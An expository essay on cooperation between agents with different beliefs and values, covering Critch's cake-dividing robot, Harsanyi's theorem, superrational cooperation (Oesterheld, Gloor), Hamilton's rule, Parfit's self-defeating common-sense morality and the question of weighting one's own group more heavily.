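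Critch's *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) gives an example in which two people, here called Carol and Dan, own a robot that will divide a cake for them. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. The cake will look either red or green to the robot's sensors. Carol is 90% sure it will look red, and Dan is 90% sure it will look green. Each knows what the other believes but isn't persuaded by it.

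They could tell the robot to give the whole cake to Carol if it looks red and to Dan if it looks green. Each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this plan, so both prefer it to sharing the cake, which gives them 20 each. But both prefer it only because their beliefs conflict. If they agreed on the probability of red, Carol would favour the plan only if that probability were above two thirds, and Dan only if it were below one third.

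Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement *spurious unanimity*. It differs from the agreement between the cake eaters, who both thought the flavours equally likely. Their plan always gives the cake to whoever enjoys it more, whereas the bet produces a total utility of 30 whichever colour appears, compared with 40 from sharing.

This is why Harsanyi's theorem fails when beliefs differ. Under its Pareto premise, the compromise must rank the bet above sharing because both people do. But if the compromise weights them equally, it must rank sharing higher whatever probability it assigns to red, because sharing gives a higher total utility for either colour. Unequal weights don't solve the problem in general, because we can adjust the stakes to create another bet that both people want and the weighted sum rejects.

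One response is to apply the Pareto premise only when agents agree about the probabilities. This restriction makes sense for a planner who cares about how people's lives turn out. It is harder to defend for a voluntary compromise, since Carol and Dan each decide whether to join based on what they expect to gain.

### Weights that shift with the evidence

Critch keeps the Pareto premise and lets each person judge plans by their own beliefs. A Pareto optimal plan then maximises a weighted sum of what Carol expects by her beliefs and what Dan expects by his. We can split each expectation into one part for each observation the robot might make. After an observation *o*, the robot can affect only the part that belongs to *o*:

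w₁ × P₁(o) × E₁[u₁ | o] + w₂ × P₂(o) × E₂[u₂ | o]

Here P₁(*o*) is the probability Carol gave to the observation, and E₁[*u*₁ | *o*] is her expected utility given that observation. P₂ and E₂ are defined the same way for Dan. The robot must therefore multiply each person's weight by the probability that person gave to the observation. If Carol and Dan agree on all the probabilities, both weights change by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same, as with Harsanyi's fixed weights.

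Suppose the weights start out equal and the cake looks red. Carol gave this a probability of 0.9 and Dan gave it 0.1, so the weights are now 9 to 1. Giving Carol the whole cake contributes 0.9 × 30 = 27 to the sum. Sharing contributes 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 20, and giving it all to Dan contributes 3. The robot therefore gives Carol the whole cake, as the bet requires.

A robot with fixed weights could not carry out this bet. Critch shows that, whatever the cake's colour, the robot would give it all to Dan if Carol's share of the total weight were below a third, give it all to Carol if her share were above two thirds, and divide the cake if her share were in between. If her share were exactly one third or two thirds, the robot could let the colour decide between two options, but one person would still expect less than 27.

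Milder disagreements have less effect. If Carol gives red a probability of 60% and Dan gives it 40%, the weights after red are 3 to 2, and the robot still divides the cake. If the robot takes two independent readings before deciding and both are red, the weights are 9 to 4, and Carol gets everything. If one reading is red and the other green, the weights are equal again.

These are the same calculations as in Bayes's rule for updating probabilities. Critch shows that the robot acts as if it were unsure which of two worlds it is in, one where Carol's beliefs and goals are the right ones and one where Dan's are. The weights serve as the probabilities of these two worlds, so whoever predicts better gets more influence over the robot's goals as well as its expectations. Critch admits that this is somewhat counterintuitive, but it follows from Pareto optimality.

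Critch's result depends on the assumption that both people know each other's beliefs and have already taken them into account. If Dan has seen evidence that Carol hasn't seen, she should want to learn it before betting against him, and might accept a lower weight in exchange. People might also misreport their beliefs to get better terms.

### Whether the loser should comply

Critch imagines a machine that carries out the plan, so Dan can't back out after the cake looks red. If the agents have to carry out the plan themselves, the loser may be tempted to leave.

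Suppose Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5. Nash's solution gives Alice 11.31 and Bob 3.84. Suppose also that they will both learn whether a distant star has planets, which matters to neither of them. Alice puts the probability that it does at 60%, and Bob puts it at 40%. They can start with a ratio of Bob's weight to Alice's of 1.65 and let it fall to 1.10 if the star has planets or rise to 2.47 if it doesn't. Bob then still expects 3.84 by his own beliefs, while Alice expects 11.84 by hers.

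| | Alice's utility | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | 10 | 3.16 |
| The star has planets | 13.79 | 2.20 |
| The star has no planets | 8.90 | 4.94 |

Whatever they discover, one of them ends up with less than if they had never cooperated. Critch's theorem doesn't prevent this, because it concerns only what each person expects before the facts are known. A binding contract would hold the loser to the plan. If they deal with each other repeatedly, the loser may comply to secure later gains, but those gains depend on the loser's weight, which shrinks with each lost bet.

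If their cooperation rests on correlated decisions, Bob's compliance is evidence that agents like him comply when they lose. That helps him only if he expects to win other bets, here or through agents elsewhere who share his values. He has less reason to expect such wins if he concludes that his beliefs are generally worse than Alice's.

Alice and Bob could make the bet safer by limiting how far the weights can move. Both gain at any ratio between 1.58 and 2.24, so they could agree to stay within that range. If the ratio falls to 1.58 when the star has planets and rises to 2.15 when it doesn't, Bob still expects 3.84 and Alice expects 11.65. This keeps about two thirds of Alice's gain from the larger bet, and neither ends up worse off than without cooperation. Bob only breaks even when he loses the bet, so a slightly narrower range would give him a reason to comply.

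Agents who can't communicate can bet only on facts that both will discover, such as laws of physics or mathematical theorems. If Alice learns the fact they bet on and Bob does not, only her ratio changes, so they no longer have common weights.

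## Who counts as a collaborator

Before Alice decides how much weight to give Bob's utility function, she has to decide whether to include it at all. That depends on why she cooperates. If she cooperates to get something in return, Bob counts only if he can provide it. If she cooperates because her decision is evidence of what other agents will decide, Bob's utility function may deserve weight even if he can never do anything for her.

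### Cooperating with those who can reciprocate

The collaborators under a contract are the agents that have something to offer and that the contract can bind, while in repeated play they are the agents that can respond to others' moves.

An agent can be rewarded or punished by someone other than the agent its action affected. Oesterheld imagines six participants in a circle, each of whom can either give the next one $5 or take $2 for herself. If they play repeatedly and each copies what her predecessor did in the last round, a defection travels around the circle and reaches the defector five rounds later. But if any participant fails to pass it on, the defector escapes retaliation, so the threat becomes less reliable as the circle grows.

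The philosopher David Gauthier developed the most detailed account of cooperation with those who reciprocate in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). A *straightforward maximiser* does whatever benefits her most at each moment, even if that means breaking an agreement. A *constrained maximiser* keeps fair and mutually beneficial agreements with people she expects to keep them too, and acts like a straightforward maximiser towards everyone else. Gauthier argues that it is rational to become a constrained maximiser because others will offer her agreements that they would not offer a straightforward maximiser.

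His argument depends on how well people can read one another. Suppose exploiting someone is worth 1, mutual cooperation 2/3, mutual defection 1/3 and being exploited 0. Suppose also that half the population are constrained maximisers, that two of them recognise each other and cooperate with probability *p*, and that a straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one with probability *q*. A constrained maximiser then expects a payoff of 1/3 + *p*/6 − *q*/6, and a straightforward maximiser expects 1/3 + *q*/3, so the constrained maximiser does better only if *p* is more than three times *q*. If only a tenth of the population were constrained maximisers, *p* would have to be more than eleven times *q*.

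For Gauthier, collaborators are therefore people who can benefit one another and whose intentions are at least partly visible. He accepted that this leaves out animals and people with severe congenital disabilities, since a morality based on mutual advantage excludes those who can't contribute. This definition would also leave out anyone too far away to observe.

### The donation ladder

Agents who cooperate through correlated decisions do not need reciprocity. Oesterheld shows this with a *donation ladder*, in which participants stand in a line instead of a circle. Each can give $5 to her successor or take $2 for herself. No participant knows her position, and all reason in similar ways.

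Suppose 100 participants will all decide alike. If they all give, everyone except the first gets $5, so a participant who doesn't know her position expects $4.95. If they all take, she gets $2. She should therefore give, although her successor can never repay her and her predecessor will never learn what she did. Repeating the game would not create reciprocity, because each participant can only help the next one in line.

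Oesterheld thinks that many real relationships have this form. A civilisation that meets a much weaker one gains little from helping it, but may itself be at the mercy of a stronger one. He also imagines someone, Luca, who believes that no computer can be conscious and cares only about conscious experience. Luca thinks there are universes that a computer could simulate, and that their inhabitants have goals but no experiences. These inhabitants can't do anything Luca values, but he can easily promote their goals. Oesterheld argues that Luca has reason to do so, because his helping them is evidence that agents he cannot help will promote his goals.

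If the participants in the ladder learn their positions, cooperation can unravel. The first has no predecessor, so she takes the $2. The second predicts this and knows that nobody will help her either, so she also takes the $2. The third can predict what the second will do, and so on. The same reasoning leads players to defect throughout a repeated prisoner's dilemma when they know which round will be the last.

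Giving costs a participant $2, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the probability that her predecessor gives by more than 40 percentage points. The second participant's choice is poor evidence about the first's, because only the first has a decisive reason to take the money. Participants 41 and 42 are in nearly identical positions, so their choices could be strongly correlated, but only if neither works out the whole chain. Oesterheld therefore suggests that it may be better not to think about what the others will do, though this is difficult for anyone who has already seen the problem. Updateless participants can keep cooperating even when they know their positions, but the first participant then gives up $2 and gets nothing.

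### Whom a cooperator can exclude

Agents who do not need reciprocity could end up helping everyone. Oesterheld argues that they can safely exclude agents who never cooperate on the basis of correlated decisions. If a participant in the donation game knows that the other nineteen reject superrationality, her own superrational cooperation is no evidence that they will cooperate. Excluding them also sets no precedent that could hurt her. Any agent who adopts this rule for superrational reasons is a cooperator herself, so the rule never excludes her.

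Narrower membership rules are riskier. Oesterheld imagines a participant called Dennis who decides that everyone should cooperate unless their name is Dennis. The others have no reason to care about Dennis's name, but each has a similar reason to exempt herself. His decision is therefore evidence that another participant, Dana, will defect because her name is Dana. Oesterheld thinks the same holds for any membership rule that an agent chooses because it benefits her at other cooperators' expense.

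However, an agent's decision to exclude others can be stronger or weaker evidence that others will exclude her. Suppose each of 100 agents can give any other agent 5 cents at a cost of 2 cents. An agent who excludes ten others saves 20 cents. If everyone else also excludes ten agents, and the exclusions are spread evenly, she loses 50 cents. But if her decision makes each of the others only 30 percentage points more likely to exclude ten agents, she expects to lose 15 cents, for a net gain of 5 cents. She breaks even at 40 percentage points, as in the donation ladder. The exclusion argument therefore requires the same strength of correlation as the argument for cooperating.

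The effect of excluding agents also depends on Alice's reason for doing so. Suppose she leaves out agents whose goals take many resources to promote, and her own take few. If others adopt this rule, they will still help her. Agents with resource-intensive goals will reject it, but if they are a minority, Alice may lose little. Oesterheld could reply that Alice is really following a policy of looking for rules that suit her, and that others who follow it will find rules that exclude her on different grounds. Whether this is right depends on whether the policy or the rule itself determines her decision. The reply is strongest when agents don't yet know whose goals take few resources, because any of them could then be left out.

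Gloor argues that including more value systems is not always better, even if their supporters are willing to cooperate. An agent who joins a compromise gets only a share of the others' attention, and that share shrinks as membership grows. Understanding three hundred value systems also takes much longer than understanding three. An agent with unlimited computing power should include everyone, but a human may do more good by helping those whose values she already understands. If civilisations with very different values do the same, each helps the value systems it knows best.

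Gloor argues that the gains from cooperation come from priorities that several value systems share and from differences in what agents are good at. Adding members does not by itself increase these gains. He therefore rejects the argument that we should bet on superrational cooperation because it would vastly widen the scope of our decisions. With that wider scope, we would also have to divide our attention among more value systems.

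A rule that favours familiar values is still not neutral. Gloor observes in the same essay that many agents probably know simple value systems such as utilitarianism, while few know parochial ones. An agent whose values hardly anyone else has thought of could help others under this rule and get nothing back. Gloor proposes that agents sometimes pick a less familiar value system at random and study how to help it, which would give such agents some reason to take part.

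He also warns against *superrationalizing*, his term for when the rule an agent thinks she is following differs from the one that guides her behaviour. For example, someone with popular values may decide that crude reasoning about the compromise is good enough, partly because it favours those values, and expect everyone else to do the same. Agents with unusual values don't share that motive, so her choice is poor evidence about theirs.

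### Partial correlation

So far, an agent has either been a cooperator or not, but correlation comes in degrees. Suppose two similar agents can each keep a benefit *c* or give the other a benefit *b*. Let P(C|C) be the probability that the other agent cooperates if she does, and P(C|D) the probability that he cooperates if she defects. Cooperating gives her an expected P(C|C) × *b*. If she defects, she keeps *c* for certain and may get *b* as well. She should therefore cooperate if

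P(C|C) × b > P(C|D) × b + c

which we can rearrange as

b > c / (P(C|C) − P(C|D))

With perfect correlation, the denominator is 1, so any *b* above *c* makes cooperating worthwhile. In Oesterheld's example, the other agent is 80% likely to do whatever she does, so P(C|C) is 0.8 and P(C|D) is 0.2. The denominator is then 0.6, so *b* must be more than 5/3 times *c*. If cooperating means giving up $3, it is worthwhile only when the benefit is more than $5.

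Only the difference between the probabilities matters. An agent who expects the other to cooperate with probability 0.95 if she cooperates and 0.35 if she defects faces the same threshold of 5/3, so her general trust in him has no effect. The appendix to the LessWrong post *Conditions for Superrationality-motivated Cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma* reaches the same condition by a different route. Alice thinks there is some probability that Bob's decision depends on the same reasoning as hers, and otherwise treats his choice as independent. If mutual cooperation gives each of them 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0, she should cooperate when that probability is above one third.

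This simple result requires additively separable payoffs. If the lone defector gets 5 instead of 4, defecting gains Alice 2 when Bob cooperates but only 1 when he defects. Alice then also has to estimate how likely Bob is to cooperate if their decisions are independent. The probability she needs ranges from one third to one half, depending on that estimate.

In a large universe, even very weak correlations might be enough to make cooperating worthwhile. Oesterheld supposes that 99.99% of agents do not correlate with us. If a billion others do correlate with us, and our cooperating makes each of them 1% more likely to cooperate, we can expect 10 million more cooperators. The many agents who benefit without cooperating do not affect the decision, because they benefit whether or not we influence the rest.

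These additional cooperators also bring losses, however. Suppose half the billion agents share Alice's values and the other half share Bob's, and each can either keep *c* for their own values or give *b* to the other side's. If Alice's cooperating makes each agent 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate, she expects 5 million more agents with Bob's values to provide *b* for hers, and 5 million more with her own values to give up *c*. Cooperation is therefore worthwhile even if *b* is only slightly above *c*, almost as if the correlation were perfect. But if her decision makes agents with her own values 3 percentage points more likely to cooperate and agents with Bob's values only 1, *b* must be at least about three times *c*. In a large population, the relative strength of the correlations therefore matters more than their absolute strength.

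### Hamilton's rule and Homo moralis

The condition for two agents has the same form as a rule in evolutionary biology that William Hamilton published in 1964. Natural selection favours an altruistic trait if

rb > c

where *c* is what the altruist loses in reproductive success, *b* is what the recipient gains, and *r* is how closely the two are related. For full siblings, *r* is one half, so the recipient must gain more than twice what the altruist loses.

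The resemblance has a mathematical explanation. Suppose altruists meet other altruists with probability 0.8, while non-altruists meet them with probability 0.2. Altruists gain 0.8*b* − *c* on average and non-altruists gain 0.2*b*, so altruism spreads if 0.6*b* is more than *c*. Skyrms (2002) notes that this calculation works like expected utility in Richard Jeffrey's evidential decision theory, since the probability of meeting each kind of partner depends on one's own strategy. Skyrms had already argued in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* (1994) that Jeffrey's theory is the right framework for evolution with correlated encounters. Okasha and Martens point out in *Hamilton's Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour* that Hamilton's original theory also assumed that costs and benefits are additive.

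The economists Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, study which preferences survive when people can't observe one another's preferences and tend to meet others like themselves. The stable preferences put weight 1 − κ on a person's own payoff and weight κ on the payoff she would get if everyone acted as she does. Someone with these preferences will give up *c* so that another person gains *b* when κ*b* is more than *c*. Alger and Weibull find that the stable κ equals the index of assortativity, which measures how much more likely people are to meet their own kind than others are to meet that kind.

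The analogy does not tell us whether agents *ought* to cooperate. Altruism can spread among organisms that have no beliefs about one another, because altruists receive more help. An agent who knows that her decision is correlated with another's still has to decide whether that correlation gives her a reason to cooperate. A causal decision theorist can accept Hamilton's rule as biology and still defect against her own copy. *Hamilton Meets Causal Decision Theory* describes a related dispute within biology. One approach counts the help an organism gives its relatives, and a mathematically equivalent one counts the help it receives. The article argues that only the first separates the causes properly.

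A difference that matters more for choosing weights is whose benefit *b* measures. In Hamilton's rule, *b* is the benefit to the recipient, so the organism behaves as if it gave its relative's reproductive success a weight of *r*. In the condition for correlated decisions, *b* is the benefit the deciding agent would get from the other agent's cooperation. These benefits are equal in Oesterheld's example only because the agents' positions are symmetrical. Suppose Alice could give Bob 10 by giving up 1 herself, while he could give her only 1.2, with each benefit measured in its recipient's own units. If her cooperating makes his 60 percentage points more likely, she can expect only 0.72 in return for giving up 1, however much she could do for him. The correlation determines how much she should discount the help she hopes to receive, but it is not itself a weight on Bob's utility function.

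### Does weaker correlation justify lower weights?

Alice and Bob would miss some trades if each gave more weight to agents whose decisions more closely resemble their own. If Alice weighted Bob's utility at 0.6 of her own, and a more similar agent's at 0.9, Bob would weight Alice's utility at 0.6 of his own, so each would favor their own utility. In the earlier example, each agent can keep 1 unit or give the other *t* units, where *t* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. With weights of 0.6, they give only when *t* is above 5/3, and they get 56% of the gain that equal weights would provide.

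One reply is that correlation should decide only whether an agent joins a compromise, and that once she has joined, she should use the common weights. This keeps the compromise efficient, but it can also leave her with no reason to join. Under equal weights, an agent gives up an average of 0.5 per round, and the other agent's cooperation would bring her 0.75. If joining makes his cooperation 60 percentage points more likely, she can expect only 0.45 in return, so she should stay out. If both agreed to give only when *t* is above 5/3, she would give up about 0.17 and expect about 0.18 in return, so only this less efficient compromise is worth joining. Equal weights become worthwhile when joining makes his cooperation more likely by over about 67 percentage points.

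The reply works better in a large population. If Alice's decision is equally good evidence about agents who share her values and agents who share Bob's, the discount applies equally to what her side gives up and what it receives. The discount then cancels out, so she has no reason to give Bob's utility function less weight.

When the correlations differ, Treutlein's model of uncertainty can combine the discount with common weights. In the model, doubting that agents with certain values are cooperators has the same effect as thinking that such agents are less common. The common weights then apply to each side's *expected* utility, according to its own beliefs. Suppose both sides have a weight of 1, and each believes that three quarters of the relevant agents share its values. What Alice's side does for itself counts for 3/4 in its own expectations, while what it does for Bob's side counts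 for only 1/4 in the expectations of Bob's side. Agents on Alice's side should therefore count a unit of utility for Bob's side as a third of a unit for their own, and agents on Bob's side should discount utility for Alice's side by the same factor.

Both sides are maximising the same weighted sum, even though this looks like bias, and no other plan would be better for both by their own estimates. The plan is efficient only relative to their beliefs. If the two sides are in fact equally common and equally cooperative, they miss potential gains. They also have to agree on how likely each side thinks the other is to cooperate, to apply matching discounts.

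Oesterheld leaves open whether agents would form clusters with those whose decisions are most like their own. Suppose cooperating makes agents A and B 90 percentage points more likely to help each other, but makes either of them and agent C only 30 points more likely to do so. If each agent can provide others with twice what it gives up, A and B should cooperate with each other and leave C out. If each can provide four times what it gives up, it is worth including C as well. So the boundaries of a cluster would depend on how much the agents can do for one another. Oesterheld thinks the question matters especially if correlations are strongest among agents with the same values, but those agents have nothing to trade. Gloor describes clusters that form instead around projects that several value systems support.

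### Whether human decisions are correlated enough

Some critics doubt that an agent's decisions are usefully correlated with those of anyone but near copies. Near copies would mostly share the agent's values, so there would be little reason to compromise with them. Oesterheld is sceptical of this objection because a decision theory does not determine an agent's goals. Agents who follow evidential decision theory can want very different things and still reason alike about whether to cooperate.

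He also considers the possibility that one agent's cooperation makes some others less likely to cooperate. If we learned that a randomly chosen agent had cooperated, we would normally raise our estimate of how many others do. Negative correlations also can't be strong throughout a large group, because if A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same.

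Positive correlation may still be fragile. According to *Conditions for Superrationality-motivated Cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, two agents need compatible decision theories, similar ways of forming beliefs and compatible evidence. Each must also believe that these conditions hold and that correlation is a reason to cooperate. Two followers of evidential decision theory can fail to cooperate simply because one of them doubts that their decisions depend on each other.

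Several conditions can each be moderately likely but unlikely to all hold together. Suppose Alice thinks that each of the first three has a 70% chance of holding, independently of the others. The chance that all three hold is then about 34%, just above the one third she needs to justify cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. If each had a 60% chance, the chance that all three hold would be about 22%, and the other agent's cooperation would have to bring her more than 4.6 times what she gives up by cooperating.

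A commenter on the post objected that it should not matter how agents form their beliefs. If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and decision procedure, and believe that they do, they should cooperate even if they reached those beliefs in completely different ways. The post's author replied that believing in a dependence does not create one. Alice might cooperate because she believes her decision is linked to that of a machine that always cooperates, but the machine would have cooperated anyway. The commenter is right about what Alice should do given her beliefs, but those beliefs can be mistaken, as the author points out.

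Gloor lists other differences that could weaken the correlation, such as how common an agent's values are, how much she has already invested in other plans, and how much she knows about other value systems. He thinks their effect depends on how abstractly agents see the decision. Two agents who ask "Should I fund this project?" may have little in common, but if both ask "Which general rule would benefit all of us most?", their decisions could be closely correlated even though they would do different things under that rule.

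A large number of agents can make up for a weak correlation only if the correlation extends to agents with different values. If Alice's decision is evidence about a billion agents who share her values and about nobody else, more agents will give something up when she cooperates, but nobody will be more likely to help them in return.

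## What follows for favouring one's own group

Most people who cooperate with outsiders still favour their own family, country or movement. Whether common weights leave room for this depends on the kind of favouritism. Suppose an eastern and a western island have the same population and resources, and their people can help one another. An Easterner might favour her own island in four ways:

- She might give other Easterners' utility functions extra weight, for example by counting each of them as much as two Westerners.
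- She might exclude some people altogether, for example by giving no weight to anyone from a third island.
- She might use the same weights as everyone else, but want the Easterners to prosper, or to be richer than the Westerners.
- She might use the same weights as everyone else, but spend most of her time helping Easterners because she is better at it.

The argument for common weights is a direct objection only to giving one's own group extra weight. Whether an islander can safely exclude people depends on whether those people would have cooperated. She can also want her island to prosper, or spend nearly all her time on it, while using exactly the same weights as a Westerner.

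### The argument against extra weight

The argument has five premises:

1. The Easterners want as much as possible of whatever they value.
2. Both islands can get more of what they value if each sometimes helps the other.
3. If the Easterners give themselves extra weight, the Westerners will do the same.
4. If both islands give themselves extra weight, they miss exchanges that would benefit both.
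5. Both islands can work out common weights that would be better for each of them.

It follows that the Easterners should use common weights when they deal with the Westerners.

Premise 1 can be true of a wholly selfish group, or of one that wants only to spread its religion, so it does not require kindness. It may not be true of a mother who thinks that counting her son as one child among many would betray him, even if it made him better off. She cares about how she weighs his interests as well as what happens to him.

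Premise 2 fails if the islands want opposite things, or if one of them has nothing to offer the other.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. In the earlier example, where each side repeatedly either keeps 1 unit or gives the other up to 2, equal weights bring each side an average of 1.25 units per round. But if the Westerners would use equal weights whatever the Easterners did, the Easterners would do best never to give anything, which would bring them an average of 1.75. They have a reason to give up the extra weight only if something links the Westerners' choice to theirs, such as a contract, the threat of retaliation or a correlation between their decisions.

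This link can be just as strong when each islander decides for herself. Suppose each island has 1,000 people, and every Westerner matches the average bias among Easterners. One Easterner's bias raises the average by only a thousandth of that amount, but 1,000 Westerners respond, so their responses add up to a bias as large as hers. She has as much reason to avoid bias as the whole island does if she cares about the island as a whole, but very little if she cares only about herself, because other Easterners bear nearly all of the retaliation.

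Treutlein's theorem supports premise 4 for separable utility functions with smooth frontiers, but the size of the loss from bias varies. In the repeated choice, counting each other's gains at half is enough to eliminate the whole benefit of cooperating. Bias matters less for projects that benefit many groups. Suppose each of ten islands can give up 1 unit to fund medical research that gives every island *b* units, where *b* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With equal weights, an island funds the research whenever *b* is above 0.1. If it counts the other islands' gains at half, it funds the research whenever *b* is above about 0.18, and the islands still get 99% of the possible gain. If it gives the others no weight, it never funds the research.

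Premise 5 is easy to accept for two identical islands, because equal weights are the obvious choice. Unequal islands need a rule that leaves both better off, such as Nash's bargaining solution.

### How this differs from moral impartiality

The Easterners adopt common weights to get more of what they already want, and they may not care about the Westerners at all. Oesterheld illustrates the difference between a policy and the motive for it with two philosophers from an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky. One recommends selfishness for everyone's good, because the best-paid jobs tend to be those that do the most for society. The other recommends altruism purely for the individual's own good, because kind people end up happier and more successful.

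Cooperating for mutual gain is like being altruistic out of self-interest. Oesterheld compares it to the behaviour of an egoist in 16th-century Spain who acts like a devout Catholic to avoid punishment, while her underlying goals stay the same. He therefore rejects Gary Drescher's suggestion, in *Good and Real* (2006), that cooperation between similar agents could be the basis of morality.

Moral impartiality also covers more individuals than the argument from cooperation does. Young children, animals and committed causal decision theorists do not cooperate on the basis of correlated decisions, so the argument gives the Easterners no reason to include them. Oesterheld says he cares about their welfare anyway.

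Those who can't cooperate may still count indirectly, through collaborators who care about them. If ten collaborators each value an infant's welfare at a tenth of their own, together they give the infant as much weight as one of them. But an infant whom no collaborator cares about gets no weight, whereas an impartial moral view would count both infants equally.

### Parfit's parents

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) gives a moral argument against some kinds of partiality that does not start from impartiality. He considers common-sense morality, the widely shared view that we have special obligations to our children, friends, clients and fellow citizens. In one of his cases, two parents who can't communicate must each choose between benefiting their own child and giving the other's child a somewhat larger benefit. Parfit only ranks the outcomes, but we can illustrate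 them with a benefit of 2 for one's own child or 3 for the other's.

| | Dan helps his own child | Dan helps Carol's child |
|---|---|---|
| Carol helps her own child | Carol's child 2, Dan's child 2 | Carol's child 5, Dan's child 0 |
| Carol helps Dan's child | Carol's child 0, Dan's child 5 | Carol's child 3, Dan's child 3 |

Whatever Dan does, Carol's child gets 2 more if Carol helps her own child. Yet if both parents put their own child first, each child gets 2 instead of 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma between two people who are not selfish. The problem comes from giving some people priority, and in Parfit's words, "It makes no difference whether this is given to oneself or others." Lawyers acting for their clients and governments acting for their citizens can face the same problem.

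The problem remains if Carol wants to be the one who benefits her child. In another of Parfit's cases, each of two parents can either help their own child or enable the other parent to help theirs more. If both help their own child, each does less for that child than if both had enabled the other.

Parfit calls a theory *directly collectively self-defeating* if, when everyone follows it successfully, they achieve the aims it gives them less well than if nobody had followed it. He does not think this flaw refutes a selfish theory of rationality, which is about what each individual should do. But he thinks a moral theory must succeed collectively, because on most views morality is a collective code about how we should all act. Adams (1989) summarises Parfit as holding that self-interest theory, consequentialism and common-sense morality are all self-defeating in some way, but that only common-sense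 morality fails on its own terms.

Parfit's argument would not persuade a wholly selfish group. He stipulates that neither parent's choice affects the other's, so Carol has no reason to help Dan's child for her own child's sake unless she treats her choice as evidence of Dan's. Parfit replaces premise 3 with a claim about what morality is for.

Parfit proposes that when common-sense morality is self-defeating, everyone should ideally do whatever would better achieve each person's aims. If some people won't, the rest still should, provided there are enough of them. Suppose each of ten parents can spend 1 unit on their own child or put it into a shared project that gives every child 0.3. Three contributors would provide 0.9 per child, less than the 1 each child gets if nobody contributes. Four would provide 1.2, so a parent should contribute if she expects at least four contributors, including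 herself. Her own child would still be 0.7 better off if she kept her unit, so she does not contribute for that child's sake.

Parfit's argument, like the argument for compromise, applies only where everyone involved would gain, so he does not conclude that everyone's aims should always count equally. Most people benefit if everyone helps strangers in distress, for example, but the rich and powerful, who have bodyguards and attendants, might prefer that nobody did. Since Parfit is addressing people who already hold a moral view, he doesn't think he can require them to ignore their own position.

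Parfit also accepts that love may prevent people from following the revised morality. Suppose two parents each have four children in mortal danger, and each parent can save either one of their own or three of the other's. Parents who love their children may be unable to let one of them die to save three others, and the two would then save two children between them instead of six. Parfit thinks it is better on the whole that parents love their children like this. He expects governments, though, to be able to stop favouring their own citizens when this would be better for all their citizens.

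Some defenders of special obligations deny that common-sense morality needs revising. Hammerton's *Agent-Relative Consequentialism and Collective Self-Defeat* (2020) cites Bart Gruzalski, Arthur Kuflik, Lanning Sowden and Kieran Setiya as arguing that this morality already contains rules or assumptions that prevent self-defeat. Hammerton adds that Parfit made a significant concession to these critics in 1986. Parfit's own discussion partly supports them. He notes that if the parents could communicate, common-sense morality would require them to promise to help each other's children, so the disagreement is mainly about people who can't make such promises.

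A critic might also object that Parfit's revision is ad hoc. Hammerton replies that common-sense morality is already a complicated set of principles, and that Parfit has an independent reason for the revision, because a moral theory should consider what people do together as well as the effects of each act.

Samuel Scheffler argued in 1997 that valuing a relationship for its own sake involves seeing it as a source of special reasons. On this view, a father who asks whether favouring his daughter is efficient has misunderstood what he owes her. This is a good reply to the view that special obligations are only a means to good results. But it does not remove Parfit's problem, since a father who values the relationship will also want his daughter to do well.

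### When only one group changes its weights

Parfit's revision requires joint action. A group might instead decide on its own to care somewhat more about outsiders. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1998) ask in *The Value of Limited Altruism* whether this always leads to better results. They model a group that chooses among outcomes by maximising a weighted sum of utilities, with more weight on its own members, and they judge its choice by everyone's total utility.

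With two groups, moving the weights closer to equality never reduces the total. As long as the choosing group gives the other group's gains less weight than its own, it will give up 1 unit only if the other group gains more than 1. Each such sacrifice raises the total but leaves the choosing group worse off, and the model includes nothing to compensate it.

With three groups, a little altruism can be worse than none. In one of their examples, the choosing group can pick either of these outcomes, which we can think of as affecting itself, its friends and some strangers:

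| | Own group | Friends | Strangers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome A | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| Outcome B | 80 | 150 | 50 | 280 |

A wholly selfish group chooses A, which also has the higher total. If the group starts counting its friends at 0.8 and strangers at 0.2, A is worth 200 to it and B 210, so it chooses B. It has become less selfish, but its new concern is mostly for its friends, who gain at the strangers' expense.

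Caring more about strangers can also lower total utility. Suppose a group must choose between two outcomes. The first gives 100 to the group itself, 200 to its friends and 0 to strangers, and the second gives them 200, 10 and 80. With weights of 1, 0.6 and 0.1, the group chooses the first outcome, which has a total of 300. If it raises the strangers' weight to 0.5, it chooses the second, which has a total of 290. The change helps the group and the strangers, but its friends lose more than the other two gain combined.

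When the group is dividing a fixed resource with diminishing returns, some altruism is always better than none, and raising the smallest weight always helps. Raising an intermediate weight can still reduce the total, because it may take resources from the group with the least weight, which would benefit most from them.

Blackorby and colleagues therefore suggest that people who want to limit their sacrifices should maximise total utility while keeping their own group's utility above a floor, instead of giving their group extra weight. Lowering the floor can never reduce the total, since it only adds options.

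This advice is useful for a single group, but it does not solve the problem of different weights. Blackorby and colleagues prove that with two groups, a suitable floor can produce any choice that extra weight would. So if the Easterners and Westerners each set their own floor, they can miss the same exchanges they would miss with biased weights. They can avoid this by building the protection into the common weights, as Nash's solution does when it leaves nobody below the disagreement point.

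### Wanting one's own people to do better

An Easterner who accepts common weights may still have a utility function that favours her island. Suppose *e* and *w* measure how well the Easterners and Westerners live. If each island resents the other's success half as much as it values its own, their utility functions are *e* − 0.5*w* and *w* − 0.5*e*. The equally weighted sum is 0.5(*e* + *w*), which is highest when the islands' total welfare is highest. The compromise therefore recommends the same actions as it would if neither island were envious.

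Oesterheld recommends this treatment for evenly balanced disputes, such as the one between the gun-control charities mentioned earlier. He observes that Marxism, Islam and the United States all have many admirers and opponents, so it is unclear whether a compromise would favour any of them.

If each island cared only about being ahead of the other, their utility functions would be *e* − *w* and *w* − *e*. These always add up to zero, so the islands would have nothing to gain by cooperating.

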